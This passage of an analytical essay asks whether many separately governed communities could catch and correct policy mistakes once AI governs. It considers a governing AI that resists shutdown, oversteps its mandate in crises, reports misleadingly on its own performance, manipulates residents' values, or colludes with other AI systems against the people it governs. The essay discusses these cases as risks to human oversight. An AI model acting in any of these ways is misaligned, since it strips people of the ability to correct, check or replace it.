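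Actors who understand the problem can reduce it by demanding a larger expected benefit before they act. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, the best threshold rises from zero for a lone actor to 0.54 for two and about 1 for four. They can also decide by majority vote. Neither method helps against someone who will not cooperate. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for sport, and their descendants overran large parts of the country.

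In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers mistakes large enough to devastate civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A city with excellent laws could then still be destroyed by a bomb from elsewhere.

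Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

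Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more able to harm the world. He also warned that reasoning from extreme cases tends to produce bad policy. Hanson wrote before large language models were widely used, so his point about the data may no longer hold.

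Smaller spillovers also matter, partly because they make policies harder to compare. Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, used mobile phone data from 2,502 American counties to study stay-at-home orders. In a simple comparison, a county's order appeared to reduce the number of places people visited by 6 per cent, but the estimate fell to 4 per cent once the researchers accounted for orders in nearby counties. When about a third of the states with close geographic or social ties to a state issued orders, those orders reduced movement there as much as the state's own order did. A state's results therefore partly reflected other states' policies.

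Holtz and colleagues also built a model in which each state chooses how strict to be. If one state is lax, another has to be stricter than it would like to compensate. States that did not coordinate could be up to 69 per cent worse off than states that did. The model is very simple, though, and the study measured movement, not infections. One state's order also helped its neighbours, so the spillovers were not harmful in themselves. With coordination, each state could have reached its target with looser rules.

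How far the harm from advanced AI spread would depend on what the AI did. If a community's system allocated housing unfairly, the harm would mostly stay local. If a community published a model that could help people design a pandemic virus, nobody could recall the copies, and everyone would be at risk. The argument for letting many communities govern AI separately is therefore much stronger for housing systems than for models that could help design pandemic viruses.

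### How much time is there?

Colorado passed its AI law in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o. By October 2026, 29 months later, *FinGREAT* was testing GPT-6 Astra. Of the mistakes in the table, only staying on the gold standard ended anywhere within that time, and France took nearly three times as long. Research on AI also lags behind new models. Papers from 2026 by Spiro and by Huang and colleagues still included GPT-4o among the models they tested. A government that waited for studies of the AI system it was using might replace the system before the results arrived.

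Slow correction is most dangerous when a mistake can become permanent. Suppose that a bad policy takes 20 years on average to correct and 100 years on average to become irreversible, and that the yearly chance of each stays constant. The chance that it becomes irreversible first is 20 / (20 + 100), or about 17 per cent. If AI shortens the average time to irreversibility to 10 years and correction still takes 20, the chance rises to about 67 per cent. If AI also shortens the average time to correction to 2 years, the chance returns to about 17 per cent. The risk therefore increases only if AI speeds up correction less than it speeds up the process that makes mistakes permanent.

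Bad policies in the past rarely became permanent, partly because rulers died. Mao's death opened the way to household farming, and Louis XIV's persecution of Protestants ended under a king born decades after his death. A governing AI would not age, and its owners could keep its goals from ever changing by repeatedly restoring an original copy, as Forethought described. If only one community made the mistake of adopting such an AI, its residents might be trapped, but other communities could still live under different rules. That would not be possible if every community had adopted the same system.

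### Faster detection

AI may also help people find mistakes sooner. For example, satellite images and automatic analysis could have helped China's planners detect the false harvest reports before collecting any grain. American states often avoid evaluating their policies, and AI could reduce the cost of doing so.

This would help most with factual errors that rulers want to correct. In other cases, the delay came after someone had detected the error. Vauban warned Louis XIV 98 years before the law changed, and Reynaud warned the French parliament more than two years before France left the gold standard.

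AI systems may also miss the mistakes they share with the systems they check. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, the judges overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they would have given the same answers themselves. A community would still need a checker whose errors were independent of its governing AI's.

### Shared rules for the worst risks

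Communities could agree on limits for catastrophic risks and decide everything else themselves. Suppose that no jurisdiction may take a dangerous step until more than half of the ten have judged it safe. If their judgements are independent and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority approves a disastrous step only about 0.6 per cent of the time. This is much safer than letting each jurisdiction act alone or leaving the decision to one ruler. Joint decisions work best when jurisdictions still judge separately, because the risk rises to about 10 per cent if there is an even chance that all ten share one judgement.

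In Bostrom's example of a narrow rule for biology, governments could have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He thinks such rules offer only partial protection against a limited set of dangers. In his view, general protection would require constant surveillance of the whole world, which would give whoever ran it the power to impose other mistakes everywhere.

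Shared rules could also block useful dissent. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that deferring to the group would have made history go better. They suggest either that scholars used to be too obedient and a tendency to act alone helped offset this, or that humanity was lucky. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, treats the admission as a reason to welcome unilateral action.

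Galileo could publish his last book in Leiden because printers there did not need the Church's permission. A shared rule that covered only dangers such as engineered viruses would not have stopped him from publishing, so the historical objection to shared rules applies mainly to broad ones. But governments would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. The Church believed that heresy endangered souls far beyond Italy, and it might well have classed Galileo's astronomy as a catastrophic danger.

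## Exit, learning and correction from outside

Independent choices, contained damage and enough time give people a chance to end a mistake, but someone still has to act. In the historical cases, people left, governments copied one another, stronger states took over weaker ones, or a higher authority stepped in. A governing AI could change how well each of these responses works.

### When leaving changed the place left behind

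The people who most needed to leave often faced the highest barriers. Louis XIV forbade most Huguenots to leave France, US federal officers returned fugitives to slavery, and Chinese peasants could not leave to escape the famine. Those who did escape rarely changed the government they had left. Outflows of money had more influence on policy. When Britain lost gold in 1931 and France in 1936, both governments gave up the gold standard after defending it for years.

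Sweden may be an exception. About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) studied whether municipalities that lost more people saw more political change. Discontent might have increased both emigration and left-wing voting, so they needed a cause of emigration unrelated to politics. They used the frosts that ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867. Bad frosts drove more people abroad from places near a port, so the researchers measured the combined effect of frost and closeness to a port, controlling for each separately.

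Municipalities with more emigration later had more members in trade unions and the Social Democratic Party, and more of their workers joined the general strike of 1909. They also spent more on welfare per person, even before 1919, when richer citizens still had more say in local politics. The result for union and party membership holds even assuming that none of the emigrants would have joined. Karadja and Prawitz think bargaining power was probably part of the reason. Employers routinely punished workers for joining a union, but a worker with relatives in America could risk it.

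The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom disputes this result. He reanalysed the data and, according to Stockholm University (2022), found that the effects did not hold up with different control variables, a different measure of emigration and what he considered valid statistical tests.

If Karadja and Prawitz are right, emigration helped those who stayed because employers needed workers. In a model by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, leaders can prevent people from leaving by choosing a better policy, and people who have a say in policy get a share of what the leaders gain by keeping them. Suppose a resident brings a ruler $5,000 a year, and a reform that would persuade them to stay costs $2,000. The ruler gains $3,000 by keeping them, and the two sides can bargain over it. If AI does most of the work and the resident brings in only $1,000, the ruler is better off letting them leave.

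People can have influence even when leaving is difficult. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa argues that people with limited opportunities to leave are sometimes more likely to organise. But strikes are a weaker threat if machines can do the strikers' jobs.

### Would AI open borders or close them?

In Gallup's 2025 survey of more than 144,000 adults in 140 countries, 15 per cent said they would move abroad permanently if they could. That corresponds to about 900 million people. Language is one obstacle. It affects both where migrants go and how well they do there, according to the research review *Language and Migration*. *Language, migration, and ChatGPT* describes migrants using the chatbot to deal with government offices, doctors and everyday conversations, though the chatbot also makes errors. AI could also help people compare destinations, and if it made most people richer, more of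 them could afford to move.

But migrants also need a country that will admit them. Brandenburg-Prussia recruited Huguenots for their skills and soon turned away those who had none. If AI makes human skills less valuable, governments will have less reason to stop people leaving and less reason to admit newcomers. A rich community could afford to take in refugees, but would do so only if it wanted to help them.

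Some governments already use digital records to control who leaves. During Russia's mobilisation in 2022, men could avoid the army by going abroad or by ignoring a summons and risking a fine of 3,000 roubles. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026) describes how the authorities then raised the maximum fine tenfold and created new penalties for people who do not report. The Moscow Times reported that 73 conscripts who had tried to leave contacted a Russian rights group in the second half of August 2026, and that border officers had stopped 23 of them. In some cases the ban appeared in the system while the man was at passport control. People who have trouble are more likely to contact such a group, so the share stopped among all conscripts who try to leave is probably lower. The Ukrainian news agency UNN described a reservist who could not leave because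 of a mistaken entry in the electronic register.

China has increased its control over people with valuable knowledge. Under rules that took effect in September 2026, it can bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Competition with the United States over AI is part of the reason. The authorities may keep a ban secret from the person banned, the Associated Press reported. China's internet regulator says the rules do not target ordinary travellers.

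Governments also restrict the movement of critics. *How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent* (Zawahir, Panait and Rizvi, 2026) describes how Saudi Arabia imprisoned a Saudi student at Leeds University for tweets supporting women's rights, then imposed an eight-year travel ban. Belarus refuses to renew the passports of critics living abroad. Some governments also ban critics' relatives from travelling, much as France punished Bayle by imprisoning his brother.

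None of these measures requires advanced AI. A government with AI that could read every message and track every traveller might find would-be emigrants before they reached the border. Whether AI helps people move would depend mostly on what governments wanted, and those that persecute people have the most reason to stop them from leaving.

Leaving also achieves little if the same AI governs every destination. In *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people's staying on a digital platform gives it authority over them only if they have a reasonable alternative. Someone who moves to another country governed by the same AI has not left the system whose values worry them. Moving to a country governed by a different company's AI might not help much more, given how many mistakes current models share.

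People might instead leave an AI system without moving house. In an earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo and colleagues imagine communities that each run their own chatbot and users who switch between them. As in Tiebout's towns, this could give people better services if switching is easy, but Leibo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people could switch in practice. Switching chatbots is also much easier than escaping an AI system that controls the local police.

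### Who would judge the results?

Governments in the historical cases copied their neighbours and allies more reliably than they copied successful policies. American states did copy successful children's health insurance programmes, but those programmes shared a goal and had results that could be compared.

AI could make good comparisons much easier by collecting results from thousands of communities, adjusting for differences in wealth or age, and explaining the findings to voters. But if AI also made the government's decisions, people would need a way to check the analysis. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such decisions might be too complex for people to review without more AI. In China in 1958, the officials whose careers depended on the harvest also reported its size. A governing AI that compiled the statistics on its own performance would have a similar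 conflict of interest.

Relying on AI can be harmless, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that it disempowers people when it distorts their view of reality or leads them to make value judgements that are not really their own. Residents who get a false crime rate for a neighbouring town from an AI system can discover the error by checking police records. But if the system gradually persuades them that privacy does not matter, they may never think to look for a mistake.

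Value errors are harder to expose because two AI systems can agree on every fact and still weigh values differently. For example, one community's system might give safety 90 per cent of the weight and privacy 10 per cent, while another community's system gives each half.

| | Safety (out of 10) | Privacy (out of 10) | Total by the first system | Total by the second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
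| Second community | 6 | 8 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

Each system concludes that its own community is doing better, and more accurate data would not change that. But if the second community had adopted a policing method that did not work, both systems would count its low safety score against it.

People could look at the separate scores instead of the totals, or ask residents who had lived in both places. This would help only if somebody had measured privacy and residents could still decide for themselves how much it mattered.

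### What would competition reward?

European states competed mainly by raising money and winning wars, which sometimes favoured good government because rulers needed prosperous subjects to tax. AI could weaken this link. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. Citizens have bargaining power today because leaders need them to run the economy and serve in the army. A ruler who gets money from AI instead of workers has less reason to pay for schools or support the unemployed. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison and add that AI could take over administration, security and justice.

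Oil has not had the same effect everywhere. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and Kuwait and Qatar spend heavily on their citizens. These examples suggest that a government may look after people it does not need economically, because they can vote, because it fears unrest or because it cares about them. Elections could also protect people under AI, but fear of unrest would protect them less if machines did the policing.

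*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing the use of AI before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax could pay for welfare, but it would not restore the bargaining power workers have now. A later government could keep collecting the tax and spend it on something else.

Competition could make matters worse even if most rulers meant well. Suppose two communities start out equal. One spends half of what its AI systems produce on its residents and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other invests almost all of it in more computers and power plants, and grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years the second is 5.7 times as large. Under the formula in the simulation of Europe and China, ignoring mountains and bad weather, it would win about 85 per cent of the wars between them. Part of the money spent on people's health and education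 came back as output and tax when people did the work, but much less of it would if AI did the work instead.

The example leaves out alliances and nuclear weapons, which could protect the smaller community. A community would fall behind its competitors if its AI system designed unreliable power plants or misled its engineers. Competition would therefore tend to eliminate errors that wasted resources, but errors that harmed only residents whom nobody needed could persist or spread.

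A governing AI might also treat people well because it valued them, whether or not they were useful. That would be the best outcome, but it would depend on the AI having the right values. Competition between communities was supposed to help if the AI lacked them.

### Correction from above

Higher courts and princes ended most witch trials, and the US federal government ended legal segregation. They could overrule local courts and governments, and they did not share the local enthusiasm for these practices. A higher authority that shares the error can make it worse, as the federal government did when it helped enforce slavery in the free states.

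If a governing AI is the highest authority, nobody above it can correct it, and it might overrule communities with better values than its own. A community with its own AI system under a human government is safer, because that government can still intervene, as long as it does not depend on the same system for advice.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines whether people could keep control of a governing AI far more capable than themselves. The imagined system has authority over only a few matters, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. Human institutions decide everything else, can override the system and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, so the analysis fits an AI with slightly wrong values better than one that wants to seize power.

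Rost applies six tests, drawn mostly from political theory.

| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can demand explanations and impose penalties | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
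| Non-domination | People can effectively challenge the system's power | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The system does only what lower levels cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Society can cope if the system fails | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Existing institutions can do badly on one of the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination and well on another. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. With a far more capable AI, all three tests fail together, because each requires people who can judge the AI's decisions. Using all three is then no safer than using one, just as having more jurisdictions adds no safety if they all follow the same adviser.

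An off switch would not solve this, because people would have to know when to use it, and the AI would have to accept being switched off or be unable to prevent it. Rost compares this to ancient Rome, where the Senate could give a dictator emergency powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days, but he was one man, and the citizens around him expected him to resign. More recent emergency powers have tended to last and grow.

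The limits on the AI's authority would be hard to keep for similar reasons. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it had done the first ones well. The AI might exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards. Many problems also span several policy areas, which would give it grounds to expand. Each step could look sensible, and voters' representatives would have agreed to the added tasks.

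Rost's argument is conceptual, and much of it depends on the AI's reasoning being impossible for people to follow, rather than just hidden or complicated. People can often judge a result without understanding how someone reached it. A patient can tell that a treatment has failed without knowing any chemistry, and the victims of witch trials knew without legal training that the courts were torturing them. Rost accepts that people could judge an AI by its record, but replies that a very capable system could influence the measures they used, and that it would be hard to know what would have happened without it. This reply is convincing for subtle harms, but much less so for hunger or imprisonment. People might therefore notice a disastrous governing AI but miss one whose values were slightly wrong.

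Rost also considers only one AI. Several systems that checked each other could make society more resilient and might limit each one's power. The benefit would be smaller if the systems made the same mistakes or had reasons to cooperate against the people they governed.

### What variation could preserve

Defenders of having many communities can fairly reply that variation can be useful even if nobody learns from it for a long time, because it preserves people and ideas that might later correct the centre. Parisians were reading Bayle's *Dictionary* decades after he died in exile. The free states could not persuade the South to give up slavery, but they eventually elected a president and raised an army. Rost also regards many independent institutions as the best protection against failures that happen together, although a single AI at the top would undermine that protection.

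East Germany is a more recent example. West Germany took in people who fled, and for decades their departure removed potential protesters. In 1989, mass flight and growing demonstrations began to reinforce each other. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman describes how together they brought down the communist government. Having another German state next door gave people somewhere to go and something to compare their own lives with.

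However, West Germany had existed for forty years by 1989. Soviet troops had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but this time they stayed in their barracks. If Moscow had wanted to preserve the old system, it could probably have done so for longer. A governing AI with the wrong values might never stand aside as Moscow did.

For variation to help in such a world, some communities would need their own records, skills and AI systems that the governing AI could not take away. They would also need some power over the governing AI, such as a vote on renewing its mandate or control of the electricity it runs on. Without that power, they could shelter people who fled its rules, as Canada sheltered people who escaped from slavery, but they could not change those rules.
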